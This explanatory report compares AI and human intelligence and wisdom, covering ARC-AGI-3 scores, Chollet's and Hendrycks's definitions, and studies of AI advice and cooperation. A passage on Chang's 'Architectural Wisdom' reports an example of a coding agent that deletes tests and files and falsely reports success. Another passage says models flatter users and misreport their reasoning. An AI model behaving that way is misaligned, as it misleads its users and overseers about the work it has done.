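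Collectives of AI copies have a weakness of their own, which is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. When forecasters average their estimates, the typical size of the remaining error depends on how similar their errors are. If each has an error variance of *v* and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the variance of the average of *n* forecasts is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If ten people's errors each have variance *v* and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is 0.37*v*. A hundred copies of one model might have a correlation of 0.9, and if each were as accurate as one of the people, their average would have a variance of 0.90*v*. Even if each copy had only half a person's error variance, the variance of their average would be 0.45*v*, still higher than that of the ten people. Real correlations may be different, and a developer can lower them by combining different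 models. But the example shows how a machine could be more accurate than every member of a team and still less accurate than the team. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor were wise to include teams in their prediction.

For many kinds of work, shared mistakes matter less than the ability to divide the job. A thousand copies of an AI system can read a thousand documents or talk to a thousand voters at once, and a voter doesn't care whether the others are hearing the same arguments. The systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested could do this without becoming more persuasive, whereas a campaign couldn't find a thousand world-class debaters no matter how much it offered to pay.

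Such a campaign would still have to reach voters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms and messaging services control who can contact whom, and that the number of people reached may matter more than skill in mass persuasion. Those who already have money and access could therefore gain the most from persuasive AI. If every side had the same systems, power could shift to the companies that supply them, because a supplier can decide which positions its models argue for. In both cases AI would change which people have power, as technologies often do, but would not take control itself.

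AI is therefore changing the human side of the comparison too. A ministry that uses AI to draft rules and a bank that uses it to approve loans are still human institutions, and they may be more powerful than before. But if officials sign whatever the system produces because checking it would only introduce mistakes, they are in the same position as the forecaster who copies the machine's answer. The ministry would then keep its formal power, but its officials would have less say in how that power is used.

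## Intelligence as learning efficiency or as a set of human abilities

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, at tasks that are partly new to it. The definition takes into account that an AI system may owe its answers to what its developers and the writers of its training data had already worked out. The system may then deserve little credit for those answers, just as officials who sign whatever an AI system produces deserve no credit for the intelligence behind it. Other researchers list the abilities that make up human intelligence and check which of them a machine has. Neither definition measures control over the world or judgement about goals.

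### Why skill alone proves little

Suppose two systems learn to tell forged banknotes from real ones with 95% accuracy, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. A bank that only wants to catch today's forgeries could use either. But when the forgers change their methods, the first system will probably need only a handful of new examples, while the second will need thousands. Chollet would call the first system more intelligent, as long as it didn't start out knowing more. If its developers had built in a list of forgers' usual mistakes, it may have needed the 10 examples only to work out which items on the list to use.

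Developers can therefore give a program skill by building in knowledge or by supplying more data. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered together with the right response, and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored.

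Early AI researchers expected a chess machine to need planning, learning and perception, because people use all of these to play. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other tasks. Deep Blue's developers gave it much of its chess knowledge directly, so its play is better evidence of their intelligence than of its own. Chollet compares such programs to the ink and paper used to write out a proof.

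### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's score:

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet then averages over tasks and over the courses of training the system might receive.

- *Value* is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- *Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system already contains at the start.
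- *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives in training, as long as it is new to the system.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of a good solution that is still missing, given what the system started with and the simplest solution to the training examples.

The simplest solution may not be enough. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes", and then has to label −0.1, which is also a "yes". The simplest rule that fits both examples is that positive numbers are "yes", but it mislabels −0.1. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets the right answer. Chollet concludes that a system needs more than the shortest account of the past to be ready for surprises. This is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor.

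Chollet's formula measures experience by the amount of information, not the number of examples. He imagines a fast learner that absorbs all it needs in 10 steps and a slow one that needs 100 steps of the same training. Even if both complete all 100, the formula counts only the first 10 as experience for the fast learner, because the rest taught it nothing. The slow learner keeps encountering information it has not yet absorbed, and the formula counts that information each time. In the banknote case, let value and skill be 1, generalization difficulty 0.5 and priors 0.1 for both systems. If the fast system's experience is 0.4 and the slow one's is 4.9, the fast system scores 1 and the slow one scores 0.1.

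Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, defines them using the length of the shortest possible program. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts learning efficiency as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge who struggles to learn how her new phone works may understand a hard case far better than a student who picks everything up quickly, yet Chollet's definition favours the student. Chollet can accept this result, because he allows that other definitions may be valid and claims only that his is useful for building flexible machines.

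### Surpassing humans at human tasks

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of one scale for all possible minds. He thinks human intelligence is general in the way physical fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but could not survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest known rules. They solve puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Since anyone measuring intelligence has to choose some range of tasks, Chollet chooses the ones that people can learn.

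For Chollet, a fair comparison needs the same tasks, similar prior knowledge and a level of skill that both sides can reach. A machine would surpass humans if it needed less experience than they do to reach the level of a human expert across the whole range of tasks. He sees no reason to think that humans are the most efficient learners possible. He also allows that a machine could learn a wider range of tasks than humans can, but his method can't compare the two on the extra tasks, because humans have no learning efficiency to measure on tasks they can't learn.

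### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks

Chollet published his definition with a test now called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI with the versatility of a person.) Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Models that reason at length then did much better, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that some of them had in effect practised on such puzzles. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours although nobody had given it the code or mentioned the test.

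The third version, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, stepping on a switch changes a symbol on the far side of the screen, and the player has to notice and work out why it matters. The designers relied only on basic ideas such as objects, simple geometry and gravity, and left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program that solved both could be half as long as two separate programs combined.

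The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the machine's. A machine that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the run stops there. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

The foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten members of the public try each game and kept those that at least two of them finished. The figure *h* is roughly the median among only the people who completed the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, well short of the test's "human level".

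### One model, two scores

At the launch, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the model on the same private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the *harness*, the program that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and determines how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize uses its standard harness for every company's models, which have to choose what to keep in their notes. When OpenAI looked into Sol's low score, it found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose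 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, gives Astra the same kind of memory.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large difference.

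TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter holds no hints about the games and only preserves the model's earlier reasoning. A chess player who forgot her plan after every move would play much worse, but if she recovered her memory, we would still say that she was playing the game, rather than her memory. The 99.9% score reflects the intelligence of the model and its memory together, and the same model scores 62.7% with part of that memory missing.

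Some harnesses deserve the credit for a model's score. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation considers such harnesses to contain human strategy that works on the kinds of game their designers had in mind, as Deep Blue worked on chess. Astra wrote its own tools when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes and later added others to handle combat and moving patrols. That skill was Astra's own, although the human testers had no such tools.

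How a game is presented also matters. People see a picture, while models usually get 4,096 numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. With the numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it needed 6. People need about 10. Banwait ran each version only once, so the figures are rough. The foundation denies that perception is what limits models, and Astra's near-perfect score suggests that the strongest models can handle the numbers. Getting only numbers may well handicap weaker models.

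### What 99.9% leaves out

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. By the test's measure, Astra learns these games faster than a typical successful player.

Astra still may not surpass humans on Chollet's definition, because his formula divides by all the relevant knowledge the system already had, while the test counts only actions inside the game. The foundation warns that a developer could train a model on many imitation games. The model would then start with much more of this knowledge, and a high score would show less intelligence. Keeping the real games private stops a model from memorising them, but not from practising on imitations.

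The score also doesn't account for cost. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set would cost about $700.

The scale also has a human ceiling. A machine that needed half as many actions as people on every level would score 400% by the formula alone, but the foundation caps its score at 100%, almost the same as that of a machine that only just matches people. An average can also hide failure, since a score of 62.7% could come from playing most games perfectly and the rest very badly.

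### Scoring machines on human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether Astra would remember a game the following week. An *ability profile* covers that separately. For over a century psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model* arranges the results in layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top.

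*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this model to machines. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each and describes tasks for each one, many taken from human tests. To test long-term memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask the system to recall a shopping list. Examiners judge each answer by hand, so their scores may differ somewhat.

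| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and models from 2026 would probably score higher in some areas. For example, GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from simple feedback, but Astra does something close to this in every ARC-AGI-3 game.

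A high total score can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, an amnesia that would severely limit it, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

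An alternative to adding the ten scores is to multiply them and take the tenth root. Suppose one system has full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, while another has 6 out of 10 on everything. Adding gives them 90% and 60%, but multiplying gives them 0% and 60%. A total score of zero seems too harsh, since a person with severe amnesia may still be able to do algebra and follow an argument. Which calculation is better depends on how much the task requires the missing ability.

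Developers can also cover up a gap in a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as giving a model a very long text to read because it can't store what it has learned. Summarising old messages, as the Provider Adapter does, looks like a similar workaround. It evidently works well enough for a short game, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect such methods to fail on work that takes weeks. Chen adds that "memory" means different things for people and for AI. An engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person, so it is hard to say when a person and an AI have the same ability.

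This scale can show that a machine has caught up with humans, but not that it has surpassed them. Once a system scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics, proving a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove can't raise its score. The profile also doesn't score abilities that people lack, such as holding a thousand conversations at once. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term for that kind of superiority, superintelligence, which they take from Bostrom.

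### Intelligence or achievement

A test designed for people may also measure something else when a machine takes it. The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024) reserve "intelligence" for success at goals that are new to the system. They use "achievement" or "expertise" for success at what developers trained the system to do. A girl who solves a new kind of pattern puzzle shows intelligence. If her tutor has drilled her on five hundred similar puzzles, the same answer mostly shows the effect of the drilling. Chollet makes nearly the same distinction, but he treats it as a matter of degree by dividing by priors and experience.

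Language models are trained on so much text that examiners can rarely be sure a question is new to them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or replacing them with similar ones. This would detect a model that had memorised the answers, but not one trained on thousands of questions of the same type.

A general factor among AI systems, like the *g* that psychologists find in people, would raise the same difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that many abilities of AI systems improve together as more computing is used to train them. Pupils who spend more years at school also tend to do better in every subject, but that alone wouldn't show that they had become quicker to learn a new one.

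### Whether current systems are already generally intelligent

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" made an early claim of this kind in 2023. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it showed GPT-4 solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The case is much stronger now. Hardly any human is competent in all four fields, so if generality means breadth, it seems unfair to demand more breadth from a machine than from a person. OpenAI's Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most successful human players, which is hard to reconcile with sceptics' earlier objection that models only repeat patterns from their training. On the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt calls the model a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns. Defenders of the claim can add that amnesia doesn't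 stop a person from being generally intelligent.

ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. The foundation argued in March that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and can be trained with exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limits. Astra's success with unfamiliar games weakens the claim about knowledge. But a player can see clearly when she has finished a level, while a new head teacher may wait years to find out whether she is running the school well, and even then people will disagree. The example of amnesia also supports the sceptics under this definition, because we call the woman with amnesia intelligent for what she can still do, but we wouldn't say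 that she could learn any job.

The two sides are partly using different definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while Chollet's may measure talent for only one kind of puzzle. The best current systems can reasonably be called general if "general" describes the breadth of what a system can do now. If it describes what a system could still learn, the evidence comes from short games and doesn't cover the skills that people acquire over months of practice. Chollet wrote in 2019 that general intelligence is a matter of degree.

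Researchers could settle the second question by giving an AI system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same vague instructions and difficult colleagues, and comparing how much each improved. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next, which would at least remove the fixed goals.

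## What wisdom adds, and whether machines can have it

In an ARC-AGI-3 game or a METR task, the designers decide what counts as success, and the machine only has to achieve it. Wisdom also involves deciding what is worth achieving, and someone can be bad at this while being very good at getting what she wants.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle separated the two abilities in the fourth century BC. Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes *cleverness* as the ability to achieve the goals we set ourselves, which is almost the same as instrumental intelligence. Aristotle praises cleverness when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A burglar who studies a family's habits for a month, picks the right night and gets away with everything has been very clever in this sense.

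*Practical wisdom* requires both a good aim and the cleverness to find the right means to it. Aristotle denies that a bad man has deliberated well when he calculates correctly and gets exactly what he wanted, because what he has got himself is "a great evil". He also denies that people have deliberated well when they arrive at the right action through false reasoning, like a doctor who prescribes the right drug because she misread the chart.

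In Aristotle's account, character rather than calculation sets a person's ends, and practical wisdom finds the right means to them. Wickedness distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing, so a bad man reasons from the wrong starting point. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. But a good disposition also needs reason. Children and animals can be naturally brave, but without reason their bravery does harm, much as a strong man who can't see may fall badly.

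If Aristotle is right, a machine would need something like a good character to be wise, and better reasoning alone wouldn't provide it. But his explanation is open to doubt, because someone with bad aims may not be deceived about what is best. A corrupt mayor may know that the town needs a sewer more than he needs a villa, and build the villa anyway. Still, few people would call him wise, so wisdom may require good aims even if Aristotle was wrong about why.

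### What psychologists have added

Robert Sternberg's definition of intelligence includes adapting to an environment, shaping it and choosing a new one. His balance theory of wisdom (1998) keeps all three and adds a purpose. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as using knowledge and skill, guided by positive ethical values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances her own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term. The theory therefore restricts which goals count as wise and specifies whose interests matter, but the person must still judge where the right balance lies.

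In July 2019, a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle what they agreed on, using a survey of others in the field. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues published the result, which they call the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). Their reply to critics, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, names the model's two parts. *Moral aspirations* include seeking the truth and the common good. *Perspectival metacognition* means monitoring one's own thinking, knowing its limits, and looking at a problem from other people's points of view.

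The common model puts more weight than Sternberg's on doubting oneself. A minister may sincerely want the common good and weigh everyone's interests as he imagines them, without ever asking anyone. Under this model, he has the moral half of wisdom but falls short on the half that includes self-doubt.

Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, accepts both parts of the model but argues that they describe wise reasoning, which is easier than wise behaviour. A psychologist who had studied wisdom for more than 20 years, she writes that she could answer a stranger's problem in a way that would probably score as wise, yet in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or wants to. She thinks the model leaves out the ability to manage one's feelings. In an earlier survey she cites, 30 experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics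 to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest at 8.8, but empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0.

Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, draws a different contrast, between *self-assertive intelligence*, which tries to control the world and treats every threat as coming from outside, and *self-examining intelligence*, which looks within for the cause of failure. He sees the self-assertive kind both in the superintelligent machine that people fear and in the people who respond by planning how to keep such machines as slaves. He recalls that Linnaeus first defined the human species with the instruction to know itself, and only later called it wise.

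This is a good description of a common human failing, but it doesn't show that fear of AI is mistaken, because some threats do come from outside. A woman whose boss bullies her may waste years asking what she did wrong. Self-examination doesn't guarantee good aims either, since a con man who honestly reviews why his last victim got suspicious will be better at cheating the next one.

### A manager told to cut waiting times

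Suppose a hospital's board tells its manager to cut the average wait for an operation. One morning, a surgeon has to do a three-hour hip replacement and two cataract operations that take an hour each.

| Order | Hip patient waits | Cataract patients wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip first | 0 hours | 3 and 4 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Cataracts first | 2 hours | 0 and 1 hour | 1 hour |

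A clever manager cuts the average wait by more than half by putting the short operations first, although the surgeon does the same work and finishes at the same time. This is sensible on a single morning, but new cataract patients arrive every week, and if they always go first, a woman with a ruined hip may never get her operation. The board's instruction doesn't forbid this, nor does it stop the manager from improving the figures further by counting the wait from the second appointment instead of the first, or by removing anyone who doesn't answer a letter from the list.

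A wise manager would first ask why the board wants shorter waits. Presumably it is because people are in pain, and some get worse while they wait. She would then think about people the average leaves out, such as patients who have dropped off the list, and next year's patients, who will wait longer if overworked nurses resign. Sternberg would allow her to count her own interests too, since she may lose her job over this.

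She would also know that she doesn't understand everything that happens in the building, so she would ask the clerks who book the operating theatres. If she had the self-examining intelligence Segerdahl describes, she would check whether the rota she introduced last spring had caused the delays. She might then go back to the board, propose a maximum wait that depends on each case's urgency, and warn them that the average wait will rise for a while.

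She still needs cleverness to run the theatres well and persuade the board, and she may fail anyway. The board could sack her and appoint someone willing to leave the hip patients at the back of the queue. We therefore can't tell from results alone which manager was wise, so a test for wisdom also has to look at how people reach their decisions.

### Whether metacognition is the missing part

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems lack wisdom mainly because they lack metacognition. They think people need wisdom for problems that no analytic method can solve. In some of these, the values at stake can't be measured on a single scale. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the decision will change what the person wants, as having a child often does.

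On their account, people approach such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about how things might turn out. People manage both through metacognition, by getting the information a rule needs, choosing between rules that conflict, and noticing when a rule is about to produce something absurd. In one of their examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your judgement" and "trust people who know the subject" are both good rules, and Daphne is wise because she can tell which one applies.

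A language model can easily recite both rules, but Johnson and colleagues think it is much worse at choosing between them. They cite studies in which models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

Part of what is missing is *calibration*, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose an AI system gains 1 point for each correct action, loses 9 for each wrong one, and can instead ask a person at no cost. If its chance of being right is *p*, acting is worth

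p − 9(1 − p)

points on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.9. A system that is right 80% of the time, and knows it, will ask. If it wrongly believes that it is right 95% of the time, it will act, and lose 1 point per action on average. Raising its accuracy to 85% would only halve the loss, while good calibration would remove it.

Johnson and colleagues suggest several ways to improve machine metacognition:

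- A system could stop and reconsider whenever its confidence falls below a set level.
- A separate program could check its reasoning for contradictions.
- Several independently trained systems could debate an answer before giving it.
- Developers could first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act accordingly.

They warn that training is difficult because developers usually reward a model's output, which can please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

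Some of their evidence is now old. They already saw rudimentary metacognition in the best models of early 2025, and newer models complete METR tasks that require them to correct their own mistakes. But a program can check the results of those tasks, and no such check would show that a hospital manager had forgotten the hip patients.

Their proposal also covers only half of the common wisdom model. The calculation about when to ask for help works just as well for a system rewarded for successfully falsifying records. Johnson and colleagues point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and hope that wise AI would too. That is possible, but the two may go together in people because of something machines lack, such as sympathy. A con man needs to know the limits of his knowledge and see things from his victim's point of view, but these skills don't make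 him more moral.

They do discuss the aims of AI systems. Because people disagree about values, they suggest aligning AI with good strategies for reasoning instead of with the "right" values. One such strategy is to avoid any action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. This rule seems sensible, but it already assumes that the system should take those norms seriously, which is itself a value.

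### Adding wisdom from outside

*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) addresses where the aims should come from more directly, concluding that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, defines intelligence as optimising for a given goal, and wisdom as governing whether to optimise for that goal at all. In one of his examples, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a collection of program files. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The collection looks tidier, but nobody can easily tell when the program breaks.

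Chang proposes a separate layer that changes the goal before the system begins to pursue it:

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

U is the original goal, expressed as a score, and U′ is the revised one. H is how far ahead the system counts consequences, R is whose interests it counts, and the term I marks losses that nobody can undo or make up for. The system may not silently ignore any of these three. In the hospital, U might reward a lower average wait this year. A longer H would include the nurses who resign next year, a wider R would include the patients who dropped off the list, and the term I would rule out making anyone wait until surgery could no longer help.

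Other parts of the layer check whether an action is permissible under legitimate authority, and pause, refuse or refer hard cases to people, who can also revise the rules. Chang keeps the different assessments separate at first, because adding them up too early would let a good result on one offset a bad result on another. A schedule that abandoned ten hip patients might get an excellent total if it saved thousands of cataract patients an hour each.

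Chang gives several arguments for his claim that more intelligence won't produce wisdom. One is that an optimiser with a fixed goal has no reason to question that goal, however powerful it becomes. This follows from his definition of intelligence, so it won't convince anyone who thinks that general intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals. He also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

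Chang's empirical argument is that models have become far more capable in three years, yet still flatter users, invent facts and give misleading accounts of their reasoning. If greater capability alone cured these faults, they should have disappeared by now. But he doesn't give rates for these faults, so they may have become much rarer, in which case capability would be curing them slowly.

Finally, he argues that wisdom can operate without continuous thought. Odysseus knew that the Sirens' song would overpower his judgement, so he had himself tied to the mast. This is a good argument for fixed limits on what an AI system may do, but it is less useful for showing where wisdom is found, because the rope had no judgement and Odysseus used a good deal of it in deciding to be tied up.

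Chang's layer also needs somebody to decide how many years count, whose interests matter and which authorities are legitimate, and these are the hospital manager's hardest decisions. If the designers make them well, they deserve much of the credit, as Deep Blue's designers did for its chess. Chang doesn't claim that the system would be wise as a person is, and he concedes that the line between intelligence and wisdom is blurred. An agent that asked before deleting the tests would be very useful, whether or not anyone called it wise. But Chang gives no formulas for his six measures and no test results.

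### Tests of advice

Johnson and colleagues don't test any systems either, but others have tested language models on abilities close to wisdom. The most favorable results are for moral advice. Researchers compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that ethical dilemmas usually have no straightforward right answer, and that crowdsourced ratings of ethical advice may be unreliable.

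This study measured whether raters found a text wise. They couldn't see whether anyone who followed the advice was better off, and they may have responded to features that have little to do with wisdom, such as length. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, researchers scored about 200 people on how wisely they reasoned about disputes. People who used more words scored higher, even after the researchers allowed for education and mental ability. Perhaps wise people have more to say. But a chatbot can produce text of any length, so a fair comparison should hold length constant.

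Raters may also rate an answer higher or lower because they know a machine wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) avoided this bias by having 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The raters still judged only the text.

### Tests with an answer key

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of length. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave an established test of social judgement to five chatbots and 276 applicants for pilot training, a well-educated group. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, test-takers had to pick the best and worst of four possible responses to each of 12 scenarios. A panel of 109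 experts had determined the correct answers. Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant did significantly better than the applicants.

This is better evidence than the ratings, because a chatbot can't do well just by being eloquent. It shows that some chatbots know what experts would recommend when someone has already described the problem and listed the options. The hospital manager has no list of options, and she has to notice that the target is a problem before she can choose well.

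A newer study used the judgement of ordinary people as its standard. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted the average ratings. Their predictions correlated highly with the real averages but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. They tended to be too high for good and neutral acts and too low for bad ones.

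These findings are compatible because correlation is not lowered by consistent exaggeration. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 out of 9, and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect, although two of the three predictions are wrong by 2 points. The model's predictions show which acts people consider worse, but not how much worse. Such errors matter in practice because someone who treats a white lie almost like fraud will give bad advice about both.

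Predicting what the average person thinks isn't wisdom either. In a town where most people approve of slavery, an accurate forecaster would predict high ratings for it, but a wise person would say that it is wrong. The study measured knowledge of public opinion. A wise adviser needs that knowledge but may have to disagree with the public.

Tests of careful thinking have clear answers too. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a paper on how well language models judge their own confidence, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the tempting wrong answer to such questions less often than people did. A person who answers correctly has usually checked her first thought, which is a simple form of metacognition. A model may have learned from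 similar puzzles in its training data, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it checked anything.

### Tests of behaviour

Glück's distinction between reasoning and behaviour suggests watching what a model does instead of what it recommends. Researchers have done this with simple games in which each player's reward depends on both players' choices. *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a comparison with 108,000 people in which ChatGPT made the more generous and cooperative choices. Researchers at Helmholtz Munich and two other German institutions found that GPT-4 did very well in games of logic, particularly when putting its own interests first, but often did badly when coordinating with a partner.

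Generosity and coordination are different skills. If two friends want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers films and the other concerts, the best arrangement may be to take turns. Someone who always gives way is generous, but if both friends always give way, they will end up in different places. So the findings don't contradict each other, and neither shows that a model is wise. Both tests measure choices, which is an improvement on ratings. But a model that gives away money in a game has nothing to lose, so the test leaves out the personal loss that makes generosity hard for people.

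The same difference makes comparisons of advice unfair to humans in one way. Glück cites an experiment by Grossmann and Ethan Kross in which people reasoned less wisely when they imagined a partner cheating on them than when they imagined it happening to someone else. A chatbot that answers letters to an advice column is always dealing with someone else's problem. People are also wiser about other people's problems, but they have to deal with their own as well.

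An AI agent can have something more like a problem of its own when a user gives it a task it shouldn't simply carry out. Johnson and colleagues recommend that future tests include such cases, for example ethically debatable requests. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a simulated hospital's operating schedule, tell it to cut the average wait, and see whether it ever asks about the hip patients. They could then vary the details so that an agent trained to raise one standard objection would do badly. Such a test would come much closer to measuring wisdom. It would be worth running on current models, since even the 2026 study used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

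### Whether wisdom is only intelligence on harder problems

Some people would say that the wise manager is just cleverer than the clever one. A very intelligent manager would foresee that the nurses will resign, that the newspapers will find out about the hip patients and that the board will blame her. She would then do roughly what the wise manager does, but only to reach her goal. Chang calls this view the *intelligence-completeness thesis* and admits that it has some force, because more capable systems tend to handle long-term effects and other people's interests better.

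In *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, Grossmann and Brienza (2018) report that people's scores for wise reasoning are only weakly related to their scores on standard intelligence tests. To show how the two can differ, they discuss a woman who wrote to an advice columnist because her husband kept showing political news clips to their guests. An intelligent but self-centred person might collect evidence that she was right and list every time he had done it, which would probably make him defensive. A wise person would first consider that she might not know why he does it, and then look for an arrangement that also suits him and the guests.

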